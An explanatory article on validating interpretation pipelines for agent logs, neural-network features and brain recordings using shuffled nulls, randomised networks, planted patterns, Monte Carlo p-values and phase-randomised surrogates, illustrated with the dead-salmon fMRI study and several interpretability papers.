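# How to test whether an interpretation pipeline finds real structure: scrambled data, random baselines and planted patterns

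## What an interpretation pipeline is and how it can find patterns in nothing

An interpretation pipeline is a procedure that turns records of a system into statements about what the system is doing or representing. The records may be the logs of a software agent, a table of measurements, or the numbers inside a neural network. Each statement, called a reading, may be a description, a label, or an answer to a question. People used to do most of this work by eye, but they now give much of it to large language models because modern agents produce more text than anyone has time to read, and neural networks have more parts than anyone can inspect.

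Language models write fluent, specific interpretations whether or not the records contain anything worth describing, so fluency isn't evidence that a pattern is real. To find out whether a pipeline responds to its data at all, an experimenter has to test it on cases with a known answer, including cases that contain no pattern.

### Four stages

Nearly every interpretation pipeline has the same four stages. Researchers record the system, reduce the record until it is short enough to read, have a person or a model interpret what is left, and score the interpretation.

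An interpretation pipeline can, for example, summarise telemetry, the time-stamped records that a running system leaves. For AI agents, these can include prompts and responses, tool calls and their results, messages between agents, delays, and counts of tokens, the word fragments that language models process (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026, *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*). The problem is the volume of these records. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a log-analysis package on one run in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 made 554 tool calls and launched 79 sub-agents, and together they produced almost 13 million tokens. The package reduces such a run by numbering the agent's outputs in order, which keeps the sequence of events but loses the time between them. A language model then divides the run into consecutive phases and labels each one from a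 vocabulary that the analyst fixed beforehand. To score the results, the analyst can run the same model several times, or run several models, and count how often they agree. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends a more demanding check, in which people label a sample of the transcripts and the analyst compares their labels with the model's.

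*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) studies a set-up in which a user gives an AI agent a table and a yes-or-no question. An invented example is whether smaller classes go with better test scores. The agent cleans the data, picks its variables and fits a statistical model, which is the reducing stage. Then it writes an explanation and scores its answer from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). The same agent produces the reading and the score at the same time. The finished report looks polished even if the agent made a bad cleaning decision or overlooked a confounder, and it may show no sign of either mistake.

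An activation is a number that one unit of a network computes while the network processes an input. The activations of a layer form a vector, and researchers who label the parts of a network usually record these vectors.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property of the input from a network's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys early studies that used probes to predict syntactic categories and sentence length. Good accuracy shows that the information can be extracted from the activations, but not that the network uses it.

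A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates a vector of activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. From the vector $x$ it computes feature strengths $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}})$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros. It then rebuilds the vector as $\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$. Training balances how closely $\hat{x}$ matches $x$ against how many features are used.

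SAEs typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 features, according to Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *DECODE*, and these features have no labels. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) use a language model to label them. They record how strongly each feature activates over 10 million tokens of text. For each feature, they show Llama 3.1 70B Instruct 40 snippets of 32 tokens on which the feature is active and ask for a short description. One feature responds to phrases such as "will return to" and "forced to retreat", and the model's description is of movement or change, often a return or reversal. Because each snippet is only 32 tokens long, a feature that tracks something across several pages will appear to track nothing.

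The last step is to compute an auto-interpretability score, which measures how well a language model's description of a feature predicts where that feature is active. In the original version, from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 predicts the activation at each token from the description alone, and the score depends on how well these predictions correlate with the true values.

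So language models both write and grade the descriptions. Kim and colleagues call this a self-referential loop and point out that learned features have no ground-truth explanation to check the result against. The same is more or less true of the phases of an agent's run.

### The dead salmon

The best-known demonstration that a respectable pipeline can find patterns where none exist comes from brain imaging. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and measures a blood-related signal in each. An analyst compares each voxel's signal during a task with its signal at rest, and colours in the voxels where the difference passes a statistical threshold.

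In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead 18-inch salmon into a scanner. They had bought it dead at a fish market about an hour earlier, according to Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what each person was feeling. They ran an ordinary analysis with a threshold of p < 0.001, counting only groups of at least three voxels. Sixteen of 8,064 voxels passed, and several formed a cluster inside the brain cavity.

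The error is one of arithmetic. A threshold of 0.001 gives each voxel without any response one chance in a thousand of passing. Over 8,064 voxels that makes about eight false alarms on average, and if the voxels were independent the chance of at least one would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{8064} \approx 0.9997.$$

Voxels are not independent, because neighbours share signal and the analysis smooths the image. False alarms therefore tend to form clumps, which look more like real biological activity than scattered dots do.

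Statisticians have standard corrections for this. The simplest, named after Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so an overall error rate of 0.05 would here require p < 0.000006 in a single voxel. Bennett and colleagues used two less crude corrections. One limits the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of even a single false alarm anywhere in the volume. The other limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the voxels that pass. With either correction, no voxels in the salmon's brain passed, even when they relaxed the limit from 0.05 to 0.25.

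Statisticians already knew all this, and most imaging researchers were already correcting their results for multiple comparisons. In the journal version of their paper, Bennett, Baird and colleagues found that 193 of 260 fMRI studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had done so. About a quarter had not, and at one conference poster session only 9 of 42 researchers had corrected their results.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends the term "dead salmon" to any full analysis that returns an explanation of a system with no relevant mechanism, such as a neural network with random weights. Correcting for many tests removes only the simplest of these errors, because a pipeline can also run a single, statistically sound test of the wrong quantity. For example, somebody may train an accurate probe and conclude from its accuracy that the network computes the property the probe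 predicts.

### Where a spurious reading comes from

The salmon result was due entirely to chance. A pipeline that produces verbal interpretations can also go wrong in other ways, most of which were known before computers existed.

Readers' background knowledge can lead them to see patterns in random data. King and Koehler (2000), in *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference*, gave people who knew nothing of graphology 40 handwriting samples, each with a personality profile said to belong to the writer. The profiles were made up, and the experimenters had paired them with the samples at random. Participants still saw links that graphologists claim between handwriting and character, such as small writing going with modesty. The words "small" and "modest" are already associated in the language, and that was enough for participants to see the link. A language model learns from a vast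 amount of text, so it could easily pick up the same associations.

Names and prompts can also suggest the answer. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) gives a prompt for labelling SAE features in which the model receives passages that strongly activate a feature and must "describe what concept or pattern" the feature detects. This wording presupposes that there is one. A prompt in *TerraLingua* (2026) for annotating logs of simulated agents requires the model to give an exact quotation for every event and behaviour and to omit any annotation without one. This guards against invented events but does less against invented patterns, because a genuine quotation can seem to support a pattern that isn't there.

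The choice of examples can also mislead. In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee called Washoe, who learned 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". The anecdote became famous as evidence that an ape could combine words into new meanings, but an animal that named the water and then the bird would make the same two signs. We also can't tell from one apt pair how many meaningless pairs came before it. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers of that period wrote down the most impressive feats without asking how often they would occur by chance. The field's confidence collapsed only after Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers were unwittingly prompting the signs they hoped to see. Something similar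 can happen in the reducing stage of a pipeline. Paulo and colleagues describe how, if the reader sees only the passages on which a feature is most active, the label may fit those passages well but the rest of the feature's activity badly.

Running many analyses and reporting only one repeats the error in the salmon study, except that the tests are spread over time instead of over voxels. Bennett and colleagues cite a study in clinical epidemiology that deliberately tested many hypotheses and so found associations between people's star signs and their health. With $k$ independent attempts, each with a probability $\alpha$ of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-(1-\alpha)^k$. An analyst of agent logs can make many attempts without noticing, because the analyst can vary the judging model, the rubric, the unit of analysis and the statistics. Pilditch and colleagues call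 this a "garden of forking paths". Suppose an analyst has three judging models, four rubrics and two units of analysis, which allow 24 possible analyses. If these were independent, then at $\alpha = 0.05$ there would be a 71 per cent chance that at least one finds a pattern in a log that contains none. The true figure would be lower, because analyses of the same log overlap, but it would still be well above 5 per cent.

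Lenient scoring at the end of the pipeline can let a wrong description pass. A scoring method called detection takes less compute than OpenAI's token-by-token score, because the scoring model only has to judge whether a whole passage activates the feature. Paulo and colleagues, who introduced it, call it more "forgiving" because the scorer need not find the right token. In an invented example, a feature responds only to the word "hereby" but is described as "legal text". If the comparison passages come from recipes and match reports, the description separates them almost perfectly from the passages that activate the feature, so it gets a high score. It would score much lower if the comparison passages were contracts without the word "hereby".

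### Why one kind of test is not enough

Nobody knows the correct reading of a real log in advance, so experimenters can't count a pipeline's errors on it directly. They can instead build cases where they know the answer.

A null is a version of the data or the system that the experimenter knows lacks the claimed structure. King and Koehler's random pairing produced one, and the dead salmon was another. The false positive rate is the share of nulls on which the pipeline still reports the structure. If a pipeline finds coordination between agents in 12 of 40 scrambled logs (invented figures), its false positive rate is 30 per cent. Anyone reporting a rate has to state what was counted, because the salmon scan gave false alarms in 16 of 8,064 voxels, or 0.2 per cent, but in one scan out of one, or 100 per cent.

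Nulls can't show what real structure a pipeline misses. To test that, the experimenter plants a structure, meaning a pattern built into the data, the network or the environment, and checks whether the pipeline finds it. The detection rate is the share of these cases in which the pipeline correctly reports the planted structure. A pipeline that finds planted coordination in 18 of 40 logs (again, invented numbers) has a detection rate of 45 per cent.

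It is easy to miss patterns that are really there. Dubois and colleagues searched agent transcripts for refusals using the keywords "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", and missed agents that had plainly refused in other words. Planted patterns can also reveal a reader's prejudices. In their second experiment, King and Koehler built a correlation of .98 into the casebook. For some participants it contradicted graphology, pairing large handwriting with modesty. Even with a pattern that strong, after the experimenters controlled for the real correlation, participants' judgements leaned towards the graphologists' version.

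Neither rate means much alone, as two more invented pipelines show. One reports "the agents are coordinating" for every log. It detects every planted case and never contradicts itself, so only the nulls reveal the problem. The other always reports "no coordination", so it passes every null and fails only when structure has been planted.

Both of these are perfectly stable, so stability cannot replace the other tests. Rewolinski and colleagues treat consistency as necessary but not sufficient, because an AI analyst can reach the same biased conclusion every time, even one that reflects noise more than signal. Different models may also agree only because they share the same bias.

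Repetition can still reveal problems that the two rates miss, because both rates are averages over many artificial cases, while the user usually has one real log and one reading of it. Running the pipeline again on that log, with another random seed or a reworded prompt, shows whether the reading survives changes that shouldn't matter. If the agents are "negotiating" in one run and "stalling" in the next, at least one reading is wrong or the two labels don't mean much, and the user can't tell which from good results on artificial cases.

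## Choosing a null that matches the claim

A null can only test a claim that some result could contradict. Suppose a pipeline outputs "the agents are coordinating" for a log in which a planner agent writes instructions and a coder agent edits files. Almost any log of two programs working on one task would fit that claim. A testable version is that after the planner mentions a file, the coder opens it within its next five actions more often than it would if the planner's messages came from another run of the same task. The experimenter can count how often this happens with the real messages and with the substituted ones, and a rate no higher with the real messages would contradict the claim.

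The new wording also determines how to build the null. The claim is about the link between this planner and this coder, so the null has to break that link while keeping anything else that could produce a match. The experimenter can do this by pairing the coder's actions with the planner's messages from another run. Both agents will keep returning to some central project files, whether or not the coder reads its instructions. Random text would remove the mentions of those files too, so the real log would match better than the null even if the coder had ignored the planner.

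The null also has to match the unit the claim is about. Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking*, analysed scalp recordings of brain activity (EEG) from 121 people listening to a story. A decoder reconstructs a feature of the speech, such as its changing loudness, from the EEG, and the score is the correlation between the reconstruction and the real feature. In most five-second windows, the correlation was no higher than chance could produce. The average correlation over a person's 175 windows was significant for most people, because averaging that many independent windows makes chance variation about 13 times smaller. A null made from single windows would therefore be far too strict for a claim about a person.

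### What each null keeps

| Null | What it keeps | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Pure noise: random numbers or text instead of the data | The format and size of the data | Does the pipeline report structure whatever it receives? |
| Shuffled labels | The data, and how often each label occurs | Do the labels have anything to do with the data? |
| Shuffled columns: each column of a table shuffled separately | The distribution of each variable | Are the variables related to one another? |
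| Swapped identities: agents' names exchanged in a log | The events and their order | Does it matter which agent did what? |
| Randomised weights | The architecture and the inputs | Does the reading depend on anything the network learned? |
| One reinitialised block: new random weights in one part of the network | Everything learned in the other blocks | Does the reading depend on what this block learned? |
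| Rotated activations: one random rotation applied to every activation vector | Lengths, distances and angles | Do the individual units mean something, or would any set of axes do? |
| Partly trained checkpoint: an earlier saved copy of the network | The architecture and whatever it had learned by then | Did the structure appear late in training? |

Pure noise is the weakest of these nulls. A pipeline that reports coordination in noise is useless, but one that reports none there may still report it in every realistic log, including logs that have none.

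When data fall into groups, shuffling within each group is usually best. *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG* (2026) describes an attempt to tell from EEG which word a person is imagining. For the null, the experimenters shuffled the word labels within each participant. This removed any link between words and signals but kept the differences between participants' recordings.

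Most of the network nulls in the table appear in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which also addresses the objection that such tests require too much compute for large models. An experimenter can rotate activations, reinitialise a block or shuffle labels without retraining the network, and several of these nulls need at most one pass through it.

### The Monte Carlo test

Once the experimenter has a null, the test has four steps.

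1. Choose a test statistic $T$, a number that should be larger if the claim is true. It could be a probe's accuracy or, for the planner and coder, the share of mentioned files that the coder opens.
2. Run the pipeline on the real data to get $T_{\text{obs}}$.
3. Make $B$ independent versions of the null, run the same pipeline on each, and record $T_1, \dots, T_B$.
4. Count the null results that are at least as large as the observed one, and compute

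$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

In an invented example, the coder opens 62 per cent of the files that the planner mentions. The experimenter pairs the coder's actions with planner messages from 99 other runs, and in 3 of these pairings the figure is 62 per cent or higher. So $p = (1+3)/(99+1) = 0.04$. If the coder ignored its planner, a result this high would occur about 4 times in 100. This does not mean there is a 4 per cent chance that the coder ignored its planner.

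The 1 is included because the real result has to count as one of the possible outcomes. If the claim is false and the null is a good one, the real data are one more draw from the same source as the null data. The real result is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $B+1$ results, so the probability that it ranks in the top four of 100 is exactly 4/100. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) expresses the same idea by adding the unshuffled data to the set of shuffles.

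Many analysts leave the 1 out and report the plain share of null results that reach the observed one. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, worked out what this does to the false positive rate. When the claim is false, an analyst who uses the plain share with a threshold of $\alpha$ will announce a finding with probability

$$\frac{\lfloor B\alpha \rfloor + 1}{B+1},$$

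where the brackets mean rounding down. With 20 null runs and a threshold of 0.05 this is 2/21, or 9.5 per cent, nearly twice the intended rate. The plain share can also be exactly zero, and no correction for multiple tests can do anything about a zero. Phipson and Smyth give the example of a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles for each. Even if no gene differed between the groups, about 30 would get a p-value of zero.

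The formula is valid for any number of null runs, but the smallest p-value it can give is $1/(B+1)$. *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG* reports a table of results in which no null run reached the observed value, so each p-value is 0.005 where there were 200 runs and 0.020 where there were 50. That difference comes only from the number of runs and doesn't show which result is stronger.

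More runs don't help if there are only a few different ways to shuffle. There are only 24 ways to assign four agents' names in a log, including the original. About 42 of 999 random shuffles will reproduce the original log, so p can't fall much below 0.04 however closely the agents coordinate. The experimenter needs more logs to get a lower p.

The pipeline must also treat the null data exactly as it treats the real data. If an analyst searches 512 SAE features for the one that best matches a concept, each null run must also search 512 features, because the best of 512 will look good by luck alone. An analyst who runs a language model five times on the real log and keeps the clearest reading must do the same with every null log. A null result that ties with the real one counts against the claim, so the pipeline that reports coordination in every log ties with all $B$ nulls and gets $p = (1+B)/(B+1)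 = 1$.

### Several claims at once

Pipelines usually produce more than one reading. If an analyst tests 20 of them at an overall error rate of 0.05, the Bonferroni threshold for each is $0.05/20 = 0.0025$. With 99 null runs the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, so none of the 20 claims could pass, however strong the evidence. The analyst needs at least 399 null runs to satisfy $1/(B+1) \le 0.0025$, and a claim then passes only if its observed value beats all 399. With 799 runs, a claim can still pass if one null run matches or beats its observed value.

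All 20 claims can share the same 399 runs if one null suits them all, because each run can yield a value for every claim. Fewer runs are needed if the 20 statistics are put on a common scale and only the largest is recorded in each null run. A claim passes if its observed value is unusually large compared with these maxima. The null then accounts for the search through 20 claims, so 19 runs can be enough for a threshold of 0.05, though such a small test will miss a lot of real structure.

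Assuming a shape for the null distribution also saves runs. Geirnaert and colleagues transform each null correlation $r$ to $z = \operatorname{artanh}(r)$ and fit a normal curve with a mean of zero. They read the threshold off the curve instead of counting the few null results in the tail. They checked this method against up to 100,000 null correlations per participant. With 100 null correlations, the false positive rate at their estimated 0.05 threshold was on average within one percentage point of 5 per cent, and the fitted curve did better than counting until there were about 10,000. The method works because the distribution of correlations is well understood. A language model's confidence ratings from 0 to 100 may not follow such a predictable shape, and a curve that fits well at 0.05 may fit badly at 0.0025.

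### Nulls that are too easy to beat

A null that destroys too much will make almost any claim look true. *PHYSSAE* (Patil, Eshwar R A and Honnavar, September 2026) provides a clear example. The researchers studied physics-informed neural networks, which learn to solve a differential equation. The network takes a position and a time and outputs the value of the solution there, and training penalises outputs that violate the equation. The researchers trained SAEs with 512 features on layers of 128 units. They also calculated physical quantities, such as the steepness of the solution, from separate reference solutions. For each quantity, they looked for the feature whose activity followed it most closely over a grid of positions and times.

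Shuffling the quantity's values over the grid is an obvious null, but it is too easy to beat when the quantity varies smoothly, as physical quantities do. All the quantities passed this test, each by more than five standard deviations. Shuffling removes the smoothness and leaves noise. The researchers measured correlations on 4,000 grid points, where the typical chance correlation between noise and anything else is about $1/\sqrt{4000} \approx 0.016$, so even a correlation of 0.1 looks like overwhelming evidence. Two unrelated smooth quantities are much more likely to correlate that strongly by chance, because neighbouring points have nearly the same value and don't count as separate evidence. If the grid amounted to only 20 independent patches (an invented figure), the typical chance correlation would be about 0.22. Networks with random weights also compute smooth functions of position and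 time, so they would have passed as well.

Patil and colleagues therefore used null networks that kept the smoothness but had no training on the equation being tested. For each of the six equations used to develop the method, they took 5 untrained networks and 15 networks trained on the other five equations. They ran each one through the whole pipeline, with its own SAE, and required the real network to beat the 95th percentile of the null results. One or two of the 25 quantities would be expected to pass by chance, but 13 passed with the best SAE feature and 16 with a linear probe on the whole layer.

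The quantities that passed tended to have sharp or oscillating structure. In the network trained on the Burgers equation, whose solution develops a shock, a probe recovered the steepness with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 0.85, against 0.425 for the null. The heat equation has a smooth solution, and none of its three quantities passed with SAE features, even though the network had solved the equation with an error of 0.1 per cent. Failing to beat a null therefore doesn't show that the structure is absent. In this case, every network could represent such a simple shape, so the trained one could not do better than the null.

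The researchers then saved a timestamped record of five predictions before training networks on three new equations. This time a probe had to beat the null by at least 0.05 in $R^2$. All five predictions held, with 23 of 24 individual items passing. One prediction was a negative control, which said that a probe for the size of the solution would not beat the null by that margin, because any network represents that size. Probes beat the null by the most on diffusion terms, which involve second derivatives. In one of the new equations, a probe recovered the diffusion term with an $R^2$ of 0.991, against 0.149 for the null.

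This null still leaves other explanations open. A network's last layer has to contain its output, and a probe might calculate some terms of the equation from that. When Patil and colleagues predicted the terms from position, time and output alone, they got an $R^2$ of 0.81 to 0.96 for the advection terms, which describe transport, but only 0.36 to 0.70 for the diffusion terms. Most of the advection result therefore needs no special representation. The null set also combines untrained networks, which test whether training matters at all, with networks trained on other equations, which test whether training on this equation matters. A single percentile over both can't separate these effects. With only 20 networks, the percentile is also a rough threshold. A result can pass it while one null network still does better, and the Monte Carlo formula then gives $p = 2/21$, or about 0.095.

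*RAG-based EEG-to-Text Translation Using Deep Learning and LLMs* (2026) describes a system that turns brain recordings into sentences. Its random baseline shuffles each recording in time, which keeps the range of amplitudes but removes everything else that resembles EEG. A decoder could beat this baseline without decoding anything if it produced the same bland sentence for every genuine recording and something odd for the shuffled ones. A real recording of the person reading a different sentence would be a harder baseline to beat and would test the claim more closely.

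### Nulls that keep the structure under test

The opposite mistake is to leave the claimed structure in the null, so that a true claim fails. Geirnaert and colleagues show how this happens with circular shifting, which slides one signal along in time and moves the part that falls off the end back to the start. This should break the alignment between speech and brain activity. But loudness changes slowly, so after a small shift a five-second window still lines up quite well with the original. Their shifted data had an average correlation above zero and a second bump at high correlations, which makes the brain's real tracking of speech harder to distinguish from the null.

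One simple check is to look at the average of the null results. Correlations should average zero when there is no relationship. The same reasoning applies to other statistics, so a classifier choosing between two equally common labels should be right half the time on the null. If it is right 60 per cent of the time, the shuffled data still contains information about the original labels. In an agent log, that information could be the role names. An experimenter may swap the labels "planner" and "coder" but forget that the messages themselves include phrases such as "as your planner, I suggest".

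A null can't test a claim if its randomization leaves the test statistic unchanged. Rotating the activations is a sensible test of whether single units carry meaning, but it can't test whether a linear probe has found real information. If a probe computes $w \cdot x$ from the activations $x$, and the experimenter rotates them to $Qx$, a new probe with weights $Qw$ gives the same output, because $(Qw)\cdot(Qx) = w \cdot x$. The retrained probe is therefore as accurate as before, and the p-value is close to 1 whether or not the claim is true.

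### Randomising the data or the training

Many pipelines contain a trained component, such as a decoder or a probe. The experimenter can keep it fixed and randomise its input data, or randomise its training data and retrain it.

Geirnaert and colleagues keep the trained decoder and compare its reconstruction with speech from a different part of the story, to test whether the reconstruction is related to what the person was hearing at the time. MacIntyre and colleagues instead trained decoders on mismatched speech and EEG, then tested them on correctly matched pairs. That null tests whether a properly trained decoder does better than one that had nothing to learn. It takes much more computation, and Geirnaert and colleagues object that its result depends on how well a particular model trains as well as on how strongly the brain follows speech.

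Their objection is fair for a claim about brains. But if the claim is that training gave a network some structure, as Patil and colleagues claimed, the null has to change the training.

Randomising only the test data is safe if the pipeline never learned from those data. Geirnaert and colleagues ensure this by retraining the decoder for each window with that window left out. Suppose instead that a linear probe with 1,000 weights is trained and tested on the same 500 examples. It can fit almost any labelling of them perfectly, so it scores 100 per cent even if the labels are meaningless. If the experimenter shuffles the labels after training, the score drops to about 50 per cent and the probe seems to have found real structure. Retraining it on each shuffled set would give 100 per cent every time and expose the problem.

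People can overfit a pipeline in the same way without training anything. An analyst who rewrites a prompt until its interpretation of a log makes sense has fitted the prompt to that log. The analyst should either repeat the rewriting on every null log, which is hardly practical, or freeze the prompt and test it on a log that wasn't used to write it.

### The size of the gap

A p-value shows how rarely the null does as well as the real data, but not by how much the real data win. With enough data a trivial difference will be significant. One way to measure the gap is to divide it by the spread of the null results:

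$$\text{gap} = \frac{T_{\text{obs}} - \text{mean}(T_1, \dots, T_B)}{\text{standard deviation}(T_1, \dots, T_B)}.$$

Geirnaert and colleagues use a version of this for correlations and find that it reverses some conclusions. They compared eight features of speech, including one they designed to be nearly useless. It was the loudness curve filtered to a narrow band between 1 and 1.1 cycles per second, which leaves something close to a plain wave with almost no information about the speech. This feature still had among the highest raw correlations of the eight, because a decoder only has to get the timing of the wave right. But mismatched waves also correlate strongly by chance, and the feature came last once the researchers took account of the null. They estimated that detecting it in an average listener would take 93 seconds of recording, compared with 17 seconds for the ordinary loudness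 curve.

The gap also depends on the choice of null. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), probes for sentiment in BERT-base-uncased beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but at no layer were they significantly better than probes on the same network with random weights.

Dividing by the spread can also mislead when the spread is tiny. Suppose 100 randomised networks score between 0.700 and 0.704, and the trained network scores 0.712 (invented numbers). The trained network is many standard deviations above the null, with the smallest p-value that 100 runs allow, but training has added only about 0.01 over random weights. Patil and colleagues' fixed margin of 0.05 would have ruled this result out.

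## Scrambling logs, transcripts and time series

When a pipeline reads recorded data, the experimenter can usually make a null by scrambling, or rearranging real records to remove the claimed structure while keeping other properties. The table lists common scrambles roughly in order of how much they preserve, from least to most, except for word shuffling, which comes last because it applies only to text.

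| Scramble | What it keeps | A claim about agents that it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Independent column shuffle: each agent's series shuffled separately | How often each agent shows each value | The agents' activity is related |
| Shuffled time order: whole time steps shuffled, all agents together | What the agents did at the same moment | Errors come in streaks |
| Block shuffle: the run cut into blocks, and the blocks shuffled | The order of events within each block | The work gets worse as the run goes on |
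| Circular shift: one agent's series moved along, with the end wrapped round to the start | Each series, apart from one join | The coder reacts to the planner after a particular delay |
| Phase-randomised surrogate: an artificial series with the same rhythms | The mean, variance and autocorrelation | Two agents are busy at the same times more often than their separate rhythms would produce |
| Swapped identities: agents' names exchanged at random in each round | What the group did in each round | Each agent has a stable role |
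| Swapped episodes: one agent's record paired with a partner's from another run | Each agent's complete record | This agent responds to this partner |
| Shuffled words | The vocabulary and length of each message | The reading depends on more than which words occur |

### Why plain shuffling exaggerates

Shuffling each column independently is the easiest of these methods, and researchers also use it to test AI data analysts. For most logs this baseline is too easy to beat, as it was for Patil and colleagues' smooth physical quantities, because an agent that is busy at one step is usually still busy at the next, and shuffling destroys that continuity.

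In an invented example, an experimenter counts two agents' actions at each of 200 steps. Each series has a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.9, meaning it correlates at 0.9 with itself shifted by one step. The two series correlate with each other at 0.25. If the experimenter shuffles the steps, the null correlations have a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{200} \approx 0.07$, so the real correlation looks about 3.5 standard deviations above zero.

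But the real steps aren't independent, so the true spread is wider. For two unrelated series $x$ and $y$ with $N$ steps, the variance of the chance correlation is approximately

$$\operatorname{Var}(r) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=-\infty}^{\infty}\rho_x(k)\,\rho_y(k),$$

where $\rho_x(k)$ is the autocorrelation of $x$ at a distance of $k$ steps. In the simplest case each autocorrelation shrinks by a constant factor per step, so $\rho_x(k) = \varphi_x^{|k|}$ and $\rho_y(k) = \varphi_y^{|k|}$. The sum is then a geometric series, equal to $(1+\varphi_x\varphi_y)/(1-\varphi_x\varphi_y)$. The variance is the same as for independent steps if we replace $N$ with an effective sample size:

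$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\,\frac{1-\varphi_x\varphi_y}{1+\varphi_x\varphi_y} = 200 \times \frac{1-0.81}{1+0.81} \approx 21.$$

The spread is therefore about $1/\sqrt{21} \approx 0.22$, and the result is 1.1 standard deviations from zero. About a quarter of unrelated pairs would correlate at least this strongly in either direction.

The two autocorrelations are multiplied because a chance match between the series only lasts if both change slowly. Shuffling only one agent's series therefore doesn't help, because the shuffled series has $\varphi = 0$, which puts $N_{\text{eff}}$ back to 200. Agents that overcorrect at every step, guessing too high and then too low, have negative autocorrelations, but the product of two negatives is positive, so the effective sample shrinks in the same way.

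Geirnaert and colleagues found this effect in real data. They compared four ways of making a null distribution for their speech recordings, and shuffling gave by far the narrowest one.

### Scrambles that keep the rhythm

The formula only works if the autocorrelation has a simple shape, so it is usually better to build a null that keeps the autocorrelation, whatever its shape. One way is to shuffle blocks of consecutive steps. In the example, the autocorrelation falls to about 0.015 after 40 steps, so shuffling one agent's series in 40-step blocks would preserve most of the autocorrelation. But 200 steps make only five such blocks, which have 120 possible orders. Shorter blocks allow more orders but break the series in more places.

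A circular shift breaks the series in only one place. The autocorrelation stays above 0.05 for 28 steps, so only shifts of 29 to 171 steps are safe. Neighbouring shifts give nearly the same result, so only about five of these are far enough apart to count as separate draws. Geirnaert and colleagues calculated that 100 independent shifts of their loudness curve would take at least 4.25 minutes of recording.

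Phase-randomised surrogates, which Theiler and colleagues introduced in 1992, avoid this shortage. Any series is a sum of regular waves, each with a strength (its amplitude) and a starting point (its phase). The method keeps the amplitudes and randomises the phases. *A new surrogate data method for nonstationary time series* (2010) also sets out the steps, which are as follows.

1. Compute the Fourier transform of the series, $X_k = \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} x_t\, e^{-2\pi i k t/N}$.
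2. For each frequency $k$ between 0 and $N/2$, draw a random angle $\theta_k$ between 0 and $2\pi$ and set $X'_k = X_k e^{i\theta_k}$. Leave $X_0$ as it is, because it holds the mean, and do the same with $X_{N/2}$ if $N$ is even.
3. Set $X'_{N-k}$ to the complex conjugate of $X'_k$, so that the new series consists of real numbers.
4. Transform back: $x'_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} X'_k\, e^{2\pi i k t/N}$.

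The autocorrelation depends only on the strengths $|X_k|^2$, so scrambling the angles doesn't change it. To test whether two agents are coupled, the experimenter must use different angles for each agent, because using the same angles for both leaves the correlation between the two series unchanged. The code can reuse the same angles by accident if it resets its random seed before processing each agent.

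An agent can't make a fractional or negative number of tool calls, but a surrogate of its log may contain 3.7 calls or minus 2. Amplitude-adjusted surrogates avoid this by reusing the original values. *Interdisciplinary application of nonlinear time series methods* describes an iterative version, which alternates between correcting the wave strengths and putting the original values back in rank order. *Surrogates with random Fourier Phases* (2008) warns that these corrections can create new relationships between the phases, so the null may contain some of the structure it should lack.

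The Fourier transform also treats the series as a loop. If an agent starts idle and finishes busy, the loop has a large jump where its end meets its start, and the surrogate spreads the effects of that jump over the whole run. One remedy is to trim the series so that its ends roughly match. For data whose behaviour changes over time, *Band-phase-randomized Surrogates to assess nonlinearity in non-stationary time series* (2011) divides the series into stable segments, randomises each one and rejoins them. This would suit a run with separate planning and coding phases. Schreiber's *Constrained randomization of time series data* offers a more general approach that lets the analyst choose which properties the surrogate must keep.

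### Swapping agents and runs

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested claims about which agent did what in groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents playing a guessing game. Each agent picks a number from 0 to 50, and the group tries to make the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see one another's guesses and learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

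To test for stable roles, Riedl shuffled the guesses among the agents within each round. This keeps the group's total in every round the same, but spreads the guesses of an agent that habitually guesses high across the group. The shuffle has to differ from round to round, because swapping the names of agents A and B throughout the log would leave every pattern of behaviour intact under another name. Such a swap can only test a claim that links the name to something else, such as the agent's assigned role.

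Riedl also shuffled blocks of two rounds, moving all the agents together. This tests whether the group's behaviour depends on what happened earlier, but it leaves intact about half of the transitions from one round to the next, because they fall inside a block. Since the main measures use a one-round lag, some of the structure remains in the null. On one of these measures, only about 3.5 per cent of the groups passed at a threshold of 0.05, fewer than the 5 per cent expected by chance, although the pooled result was highly significant.

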